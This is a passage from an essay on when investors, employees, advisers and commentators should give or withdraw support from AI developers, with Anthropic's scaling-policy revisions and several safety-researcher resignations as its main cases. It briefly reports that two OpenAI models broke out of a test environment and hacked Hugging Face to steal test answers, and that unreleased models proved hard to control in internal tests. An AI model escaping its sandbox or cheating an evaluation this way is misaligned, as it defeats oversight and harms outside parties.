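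Anthropic does advertise its caution. Nolan reports that hours before the listing, Daniela Amodei said at the Nasdaq that the company differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. But a reputation that helps a company can also be accurate, just as a hospital that advertises its low infection rate may be telling the truth. The charge therefore depends on the company's conduct. The signatories' best evidence is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. If the reputation is misleading, commentators who praised the company without qualification helped to create it.

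An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. This is a reasonable strategy, but it doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic is racing to build something it considers extremely dangerous. The strategy also depends on outsiders judging the companies accurately, because a company that can win praise with slogans has no need to compete on safeguards.

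Some of Anthropic's former allies in AI safety no longer accept that it speaks for them. Steven Adler told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

### Correcting old praise

Praise stays online after the facts change. An essay from 2024 might have praised commitments to pause that Anthropic had in place at the time, but a graduate who finds it today may think those commitments still apply. If people still rely on the essay, its writer ought to correct it, even though she did nothing wrong by publishing it. A dated note at the top is usually enough.

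Organisations have the same duty. In the 2024 revision of its guide, 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Lab Watch project gave Anthropic the highest overall score for avoiding extreme risks "at the time of this writing". A reader in December 2026 needs to know whether Anthropic still scores highest, and whether its score was good in absolute terms.

Someone who praised a company accurately, but knows that readers took the praise to mean the company was safe, should correct that impression too. The duty is stronger if she benefited from the misunderstanding, for example because the company hired her or gave her access. She doesn't have to turn against the company, and if she still thinks it is the best of the developers, she can repeat that and add what she thinks it lacks. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he stated how far he endorsed it, which made any later correction easier.

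### When denunciation misleads

Critics can mislead people in the same way as admirers. If the hotel clerk says only that Anna is not a safe guide, the tourist may hire one of the other guides, who are five times as likely to lose her. The statement's website mentions that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the statement itself names only Anthropic. An investor who reads it and buys shares in a more reckless company has misunderstood what many of the signatories meant. They could have prevented this by adding a sentence, though Verdon and Elmore might not have agreed on what to write.

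A joint statement also doesn't show how unsure its signatories are. Soares signed this one, but he writes that he isn't confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident only that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

The organisers could also have been clearer about their own part. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition, although the contact addresses on the statement's website are the Center's own.

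Some of the campaign's other claims were careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opens by claiming experts agree that pursuing self-improving AI will rapidly create systems nobody can control, but informed people disagree about this. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, contrasts Anthropic's public warnings with its boasts to investors "in private", though some of the institute's strongest evidence comes from the company's public filing for the share sale.

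The institute also quotes the signatories as saying that "we must curb Anthropic's political influence", but these words do not appear in the statement on the official website. They may come from an earlier draft. Even so, the institute should correct the quotation, because it attributes to several hundred people a political demand they may never have agreed to.

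## Conditional support: what the terms must say

Conditional support is support that someone gives on stated terms and withdraws if the developer breaks them. For example, a commentator can say in advance what would make her stop praising a company, which gives her readers something to check later. Investors, employees and career advisers can set terms too.

Terms limit what a supporter contributes, because she stops helping once the company becomes more dangerous than her terms allow. They also give the company a reason to keep its word, if it values her support, and show other people how far her endorsement goes. She can keep her terms private if she only wants to limit her own contribution, but they can't influence what the company does unless someone there has read them.

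### Terms that someone can apply

"I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" is nearly useless, because a person who wants to stay can always find signs that it still cares. Usable terms have five parts:

- An observable trigger is an event that the supporter could find out about, such as the release of a model without the outside tests that the company had promised.
- A judge decides whether the trigger has occurred, and should have nothing to gain from the answer.
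- A deadline stops the judge, the company or the supporter from considering the matter for years.
- A stated response says what she will do, for example resign, sell her shares or take down a recommendation.
- Publicity lets the company and everyone else know the terms before anything goes wrong.

The Anthropic employee who rejected Remmelt Ellen's history of the company had done part of this. Before joining, and again as new issues came up, the employee wrote down conditions under which they would quit. Some named a particular event, while others relied on the employee's best judgement. Their examples included a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. They had also resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

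Few supporters prepare this carefully, but the employee named no outside judge and preferred not to publish the full list. After Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, another commenter asked whether the rewrite counted as a violation and, if it didn't, could not see what would. This uncertainty arises when a term refers to "the policy", because the company can change the term by changing the policy. A supporter can avoid this by attaching a copy of the version she relied on.

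### Threats that are costly to carry out

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by breaking a commitment, and losing a particular researcher would cost it $20 million. It has a financial reason to keep its word only if

probability that she leaves × cost of losing her > gain from breaking the commitment

Her threat fails even if she is certain to leave, because $20 million is less than $50 million. But if ten such researchers adopt the same terms, and each has a 50 percent chance of leaving, the expected cost is

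10 × 0.5 × $20 million = $100 million

Managers may also reasonably doubt that employees would carry out a threat to leave if each would lose $2 million in shares. A researcher can make her threat more believable by living on much less than her salary, or by giving a friend a large sum to donate to a cause she detests if she stays after the company breaches the terms.

An employee's good motives can make her threat to resign harder to believe. Suppose she took the job because she thought people would be safer with her there. If the company breaches her terms, it becomes more dangerous and so seems to need her even more, which gives her a stronger reason to stay. Managers who know that she reasons this way can safely ignore her terms. For her threat to work, she has to be willing to leave even when staying would do slightly more good at that moment. She can defend this because her resignation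 would make other people's threats more believable, and because a threat she was never going to carry out could not have prevented the breach.

### Small steps

A company can also become more dangerous without ever doing anything that seems worth resigning over. Suppose it cuts the time it spends testing each model by 10 percent, and a researcher has promised herself to object to any cut of more than 15 percent. She never objects, but after seven models the company spends less than half the original time on testing:

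0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that delivers an electric current. Every week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always seems to have a good reason to go on. Eventually he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be back where he started. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step would seem harmless when he got there. Similarly, after each cut to testing time, the researcher should compare what remains with the amount when she joined.

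Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's scaling policy had drifted in this way. The 2023 version committed the company to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Samin says the company removed this commitment from later versions without noting the change in the changelog. He also says that in October 2024 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below, and acknowledged the change only in the next version.

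In May 2025, about a week before first releasing a model under its stricter safeguards, Anthropic decided that those safeguards need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of changes. A supporter who reread the 2023 policy that month would have found that the company's commitments were now noticeably weaker, though each change may have had a good explanation and few people would resign over one so small.

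### Professor Procrastinate

Supporters should also consider whether they would keep to their terms. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse for everyone than if he declines and the editor asks someone else.

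Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. Their view is called actualism because it judges an option by what the person would actually do after choosing it. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review, and his laziness does not excuse him from doing the best he can.

A researcher who would probably stay whatever the company did faces the same problem. Suppose the company is going to break her terms. If she joins and then leaves on time, she does 5 units of good. If she joins and stays, she does 10 units of harm, and if she declines the job she does neither. With *q* as the probability that she would leave, joining does more good than harm only if

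5*q* > 10(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be more than two-thirds.

Actualism is the better guide when a researcher is deciding whether to join, since other people would suffer if she stayed too long. But if she joins and then stays, actualism is a poor excuse. She can't defend herself by saying that she always knew she was weak, because she could have left. She can also make herself more reliable, an option missing from the professor's story. If a deposit and a strict friend raise *q* from 50 to 80 percent, the expected result of joining improves from 2.5 units of harm to 2 units of good.

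### Broken promises and other disappointments

A company can change course without giving its supporters grounds for complaint. Samin reports that Dustin Moskovitz and the FTX executive Nishad Singh both came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and would release a model only after a competitor had released an equally capable one. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said pushed the frontier. Some employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been the company's working priority at the time, but never an explicit commitment.

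The public evidence consists mostly of people's recollections, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If Dario Amodei made these investors a promise, the company broke it, and they have a complaint even if the release was good for the world. If he only told them his plans, the company was free to change them, but he should have told anyone he knew was relying on those plans about the change before they gave the company more money or more years of work.

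The investors may instead have read too much into a friendly conversation. Such a mistake is normally the supporter's own problem, unless the company encouraged it, or noticed it and didn't correct it because it was useful. T. M. Scanlon holds that someone who deliberately gives another person an assurance, knowing that the other person wants it, is bound by it much as by a promise. On this view, a founder who meant to reassure an investor and knew that he had succeeded would be bound however carefully he had phrased the assurance.

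A company may also revise a commitment under a procedure it announced from the start. A landlord who keeps the right to change the house rules can ban bicycles from the hallway, and his tenants can hardly say he broke his word. But if he uses the same right to turn off the heating in January, they have a serious complaint, even if he gave proper notice. Supporters may object to a revision if it removes something they had good reason to think was fixed, if the company hides it, or if the reason for it is bad.

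### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original scaling policy was a set of conditional commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The policy described the safeguards for its early levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures.

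These commitments said how the company would respond and were well publicized, but the company judged itself and the triggers proved hard to observe. Anthropic says that once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower studies were finished, more powerful models were available.

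On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the recommended standards alone. It still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
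- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careful company and a careless one are equally advanced, which is when a promise to pause unilaterally would matter most. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not oblige it to pause, so supporters cannot hold it to doing so.

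The company's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others press ahead, it argues, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up because he knew the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer onto the rocks. Whether the company was right to release itself from its commitment depends on whether pausing had become dangerous or only unattractive.

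The argument could be correct. In the first example about a careful company, that company won the race half the time and the total risk was 17 percent. Suppose a pause cuts its chance of winning to 20 percent but also cuts the risk from its own models from 10 percent to 2. If the rival keeps hurrying, the total risk rises to

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 24% = 19.6%

But if the rival relaxes once nobody is close behind it, and its own figure drops back to 20 percent, the total is

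0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

and the pause makes everyone safer. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how rivals would react, which it has not shown.

Critics can also reply that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause even if others do not matters only when others keep going, so their refusal to pause is a weak reason for withdrawing it. Anthropic answers that it had hoped governments would recognise the danger and coordinate by the time its models reached the higher levels. Governments moved slowly, and the company now thinks that one developer may be unable to meet the strictest standards without their help. This is a real change in its situation, but if the promise depended on governments acting, the company should have said so from the start.

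Samin anticipated much of this argument. Months before the rewrite, he urged Anthropic's staff to ask whether its leaders would keep their commitments if the alternative was falling behind. He also asked why a company that worried about the race consistently opposed rules that would slow everyone down. He accuses it of trying to weaken or kill SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, in particular by opposing any penalties that would apply before a disaster had happened or was imminent. Anthropic argued at the time that nobody knew what the best safety practices were. This history makes it harder for the company to blame others for the lack of regulation, but it does not refute the company's reasoning, because SB 1047 would not have made anyone pause.

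Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe the rewrite broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. These views go too far, because the company announced the change, gave its reasons and acted before its models had reached the policy's higher levels. It also says it chose not to define those levels in a way that would make compliance easy.

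The rewrite is better described as a revision than a broken promise, but supporters still have grounds for complaint. In 2024 Evan Hubinger described the strategy as writing commitments that would keep Anthropic from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scaling only within them. People who joined on that understanding had good reason to think the promise to pause was firmer than ordinary company policy. Anthropic resembles a Professor Procrastinate who tells the editor before the deadline that he won't write the review. That is much better than saying nothing, but he accepted the invitation more than two years ago, and others have relied on him since.

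### The threshold of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets this threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that the company can "observe or expect" and that plausibly results in large part from AI doing the research. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and at double the pace it is

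9² = 81-fold

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, and relying on expectations is sensible, since a company that waits for the results of faster research will act too late. But the filing doesn't specify which future models the company meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

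Outsiders had already questioned where the threshold was. On 6 November, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold.

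A difference this small needs a trusted judge and open evidence. METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason, but a supporter whose terms refer to this threshold still has to take someone's word for whether Anthropic has met it.

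Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to do very little beyond what it was already doing. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, alignment assessments, and comprehensive logs that AI searches for suspicious behaviour by people or other AIs. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a version of this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, though the company made that assessment itself.

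The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model beyond the threshold. But the company said its overall pace had met the threshold while doubting that its newest released model had, so it could argue that the requirement did not yet apply to any model. Strong competitors were close to it, so it could hardly claim the kind of lead that would oblige it to delay. The company recommends that all developers at this stage make strong arguments that nobody can steal or misuse their models and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own, but it does not promise to stop if it cannot make those arguments itself.

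Nevertheless, Anthropic did slow down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model. The announcement counts against Mowshowitz (2026), who had concluded from the company's filing in October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would not slow down alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which suggests that slowing down alone is not always ruinous. But the 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, and a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

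### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superintelligence team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. This promise looks more precise than Anthropic's because it gives an amount and a period. But it did not specify how much the team should receive in any one year, nobody outside could see how OpenAI allocated its computing power, and OpenAI named no consequence for falling short. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after making the promise.

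If the team received far less than its share, as Raemon concluded, OpenAI broke a promise, because it had not reserved the right to revise that commitment. Its supporters learned of the problem mainly from people who had left. Anthropic's supporters could read the new policy and the company's reasons for it on the day it took effect. They had less reason to complain of deception, even though Anthropic withdrew a more important commitment.

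### Terms for a safety researcher

A researcher who joins Anthropic's safety staff in December 2026 could write terms like these:

1. She relies on version 3.4 of the scaling policy and attaches a copy. If the company changes the policy, her terms stay the same until she changes them in writing.
2. Her terms come into force if the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one within 14 days, spends less than 80 percent of the December 2026 hours on testing a comparable model for dangerous abilities, or publishes a heavily redacted risk report without an independent review appearing within 60 days.
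3. A friend who owns no AI shares and works outside the industry decides whether one of these things has happened. She answers his questions as fully as her duty of confidentiality allows.
4. He decides within 14 days of hearing about a possible breach. If the company withholds the information he needs for another 30 days, he assumes that the breach occurred.
5. After a breach she stops helping with releases immediately, and she resigns after 60 days unless the company has corrected it.
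6. She gives the terms to her manager before her first day and publishes them on her own website. Every six months she adds a note saying whether they still hold.
7. She leaves $50,000 with her friend. If she stays in breach of her own terms, he gives it to a lobbying group that opposes AI regulation.

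## When a broken commitment obliges a supporter to withdraw

Ben lends his sister his car for the evening because she has promised not to drink. At nine o'clock he sees her finish a third glass of wine. He should ask for the keys back, even though he was right to lend her the car at seven. The argument for withdrawing support from an AI developer is similar:

1. The supporter was justified in helping the company only because it had committed itself to a certain precaution.
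2. The company has given up that commitment.
3. Nothing else now justifies helping it.
4. She should therefore stop.

A supporter can lose her justification without the company breaking a promise. If a researcher joined Anthropic only because it had promised to pause when its safeguards fell short, she lost her justification for working there in February 2026, when the company withdrew that promise, even if it was entitled to revise its policy. A real breach also makes the company's other promises harder to believe. If she has published her conditions for staying, other people may have joined because they expected her to leave if the company violated them.

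Supporters usually dispute the third premise, because someone who loses one justification may find another. She can test the new justification by asking whether she would take the job knowing what she knows now. If not, she needs a special reason to stay, such as a half-finished monitoring system that only she understands, and she should leave once that reason no longer applies.

### Reasons to stay

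A supporter's claim that the company is still the least bad developer matters only if somebody has to build frontier AI.

Suppose that in the first example about a careful company, a broken commitment raises its chance of causing a catastrophe when it wins the race from 10 percent to 15. With the rival's figure still at 24 percent, the total risk is

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 24% = 19.5%

which is still slightly better than the 20 percent without the company. But if the company's figure rises to 18 percent, the total is 21 percent. The company is still more careful than its rival, yet everyone would be safer without it. The reply therefore succeeds only if the company still lowers the total risk. Even then, an employee who stays should refuse to help with the particular risk that the commitment ruled out, unless taking it was necessary to prevent something worse.

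The ranking can also change quickly. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of possible cybersecurity dangers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Astra may have been more dangerous, so this doesn't show that OpenAI had become the more careful company. But someone who decided in 2023 that Anthropic was the least bad developer should not still rely on that comparison.

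Other supporters say that they would lose their influence by leaving. The breach is itself evidence about how much they have. Suppose a researcher thought it equally likely that her objections carried weight with the company's leaders or that they carried none. If the leaders would have broken the commitment 20 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second, then after the breach her confidence that she has influence should fall to

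(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

A supporter has a better case for staying if she can name a decision that is still open and explain how she could affect it. A member of a review board that votes next month on whether to release a model should probably stay for the vote. If she loses, she should not simply start waiting for the next one.

The last common reply is that someone else will take the supporter's place. Sometimes this happens quickly. Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But being easy to replace justifies staying only if the successor would do more harm. That may be true of a security engineer whose likely replacement is careless, but it is seldom true of an engineer who makes models more capable.

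### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first and wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using it. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, as Rotblat (1985) recalls in *Leaving the bomb project*. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the project was betraying an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he feared an arms race between East and West.

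Even so, Rotblat stayed for another nine months. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had doubted from the beginning whether he was right to be there, but could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted most of it, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, a memorial article, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build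 a bomb.

Groves's remark had shaken Rotblat, but he left because the danger that justified his work had gone. Someone who supports a careful AI company because reckless rivals are pressing ahead is also relying on a danger that could end. If those rivals agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that they had, she would have to withdraw her support from any company that carried on, even if it had kept all its promises.

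Rotblat later asked why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not leave. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought they should join the debate about its use only after the test. Others meant to wait until peace returned, because they thought the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Those who waited for the test in July 1945 had only three weeks to join the debate before the bombing of Hiroshima.

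Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American project because he feared a German bomb, stayed and organised a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed it in July 1945. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

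Neither man prevented the bombing. Rotblat at least stopped contributing, but because he could not say why he left, his departure gave his colleagues no reason to follow him. Someone who leaves in protest needs to be free to explain the decision. Szilard stayed and could still collect signatures, but his superiors controlled whether they reached the president, so people who stay to object also need a way to reach decision-makers that their managers can't block.

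### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it by objecting (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to object. Managers are more likely to listen to people who might leave, so voice works better when exit is possible. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and those who remain object less effectively.

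Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months in 2024. Each of them may have been right to leave, but anyone who stayed had fewer allies.

Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. Unlike a customer who switches soap brands, an engineer who leaves a dangerous AI company is still in danger from it. He thought that people in her position have a reason to resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside. He also noticed that the more harm an organisation threatens to do, the more its loyal members may feel they have to stay to prevent the worst.

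A quiet departure ends the supporter's contribution, but the company can explain it however it likes. Leaving quietly is enough when she contributed little and nobody relied on her. A public resignation tells other people what went wrong and gives the company more reason to avoid another breach, though she can do it only once and usually loses her access. Staying to object makes sense while a decision is still open and she has allies, provided she sets a date for leaving if nothing changes. After a serious breach, a well-known employee should normally resign publicly, because outsiders may mistake a quiet departure for an ordinary change of job.

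### Three resignations

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after gradually losing trust in its leaders. He had hoped the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to building very powerful AI. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all the shares they had earned.

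Kokotajlo refused to sign so that he could criticise the company in future. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, he estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Another participant asked whether he would have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Someone replied that people who have signed such agreements should not lead work on AI safety, especially on policy, and that Kokotajlo might well lead such work. This is a good reason to refuse for someone who intends to speak about the company, though someone with nothing to say about it might do more good by signing and donating the money.

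On 23 May 2024, about a week after Vox published Piper's report, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism. It also told them it would not cancel any shares they had earned, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing in the end. This is the clearest result that followed any of the three resignations, though it protected people's freedom to speak and did not itself make any model safer.

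Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, left on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no broken commitment and said he hoped to study poetry. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised much about the company and announced a period of silence.

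The letter made news but had no obvious effect on Anthropic, which 15 days later withdrew its promise to pause. Sharma may have had no particular breach to report, or may not have been free to describe one. But readers could not tell from the letter whether anything had gone wrong at the company that they should act on. If he knew of a serious breach, he owed them more information than the letter gave.

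Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

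Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have been entitled to his shares, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. The main difference this time was that more people heard the warning and politicians were more ready to respond. Earlier resignations that seemed to achieve nothing may have helped prepare that audience, though nobody can measure how much.

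All three described a loss of confidence that had built up over time, and none rested his public case mainly on one broken promise. Such a loss of confidence can be a good reason to leave, but a company can more easily attribute it to the employee's temperament. If an employee had published specific terms before joining, reporters could ask the company whether it had broken them.

### Objecting from inside

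Coxon had tried speaking out six weeks before he resigned. He is listed as a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by AI company staff, in a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, the day the statement appeared. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees had signed (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The week before the statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

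In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at once. According to one early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it.

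Some of the comments were much stronger than the statement. One Google employee worried that the company was making a catastrophe much more likely by contributing to the race. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's project "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nate Soares thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing or more than 90 percent, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger, but thought it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatures.

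The statement was valuable as evidence of what staff wanted. A senior engineer at Google commented that coordination becomes possible once staff in every lab, in China as well as the US, can see that the others also want to slow down. The statement was much less effective as pressure on the companies. The chief executive signed it too, so it was hardly a protest against him, and signing did not commit anyone to leave. The tenth of Anthropic's staff who signed could have had far more leverage if they had also agreed to stop work on the next model unless the company met a specific condition by a specific date, though many of them would probably have refused to sign that.

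In November some staff spoke to the press instead. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff who knew what release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

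An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The last remark matters for supporters whose terms mention only public releases, because a company could spend months using a dangerous model internally to build its successor without breaching those terms.

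Speaking anonymously lets employees warn the public without losing their jobs, but it is a weak way to make a company keep its commitments. Outsiders can't check who is speaking or what they saw, and executives don't know which employees they would lose by ignoring the warning. An employee who tells a reporter that training should stop but keeps training models has not withdrawn, because she is still helping to do what she thinks nobody should do.

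### What different supporters have to withdraw

An employee can withdraw in stages. As soon as she concludes that the company has broken a serious commitment, she can refuse to work on whatever the commitment ruled out. She may then need a few weeks to hand over security or monitoring work that protects people. If her income or visa depends on the job, that can excuse a short delay but not several more years of training models. A safety researcher whose methods help every developer may have good reason to stay after a breach that obliges an engineer at the same company to leave.

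An investor cannot take back money the company has already spent, so her first duty is to provide no more, whether by joining the next funding round or by buying newly issued shares. If she has enough votes to influence the company, she should use them to try to get the commitment restored before she considers selling.

A career adviser can easily withdraw a recommendation, so she has less excuse for delay. Every week she leaves it up, she may send someone else to the company. If the breach affects only some jobs, she can go on recommending the rest, but she should explain what has changed. She can't undo her earlier advice, and the people who took it must decide for themselves whether to stay.

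A commentator has to withdraw only the praise that depended on the commitment. If she praised a company for promising outside tests and it then skips them, she should say so, but she may still praise its research on deception.

### After withdrawal

Someone who withdraws should first tell the people who relied on her. If she persuaded friends to join, she should preferably tell them before they accept another year's shares. She should also disclose evidence of danger as far as the law allows. Kokotajlo took on no new obligations when he left OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him. One participant in the discussion about him thought agreements to protect particular information were quite reasonable, but saw agreements not to criticise a company as much more of a problem, especially if they were secret. Another suggested that people publicly list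 the confidentiality agreements they have signed, which would let readers know when someone's silence might not mean approval.

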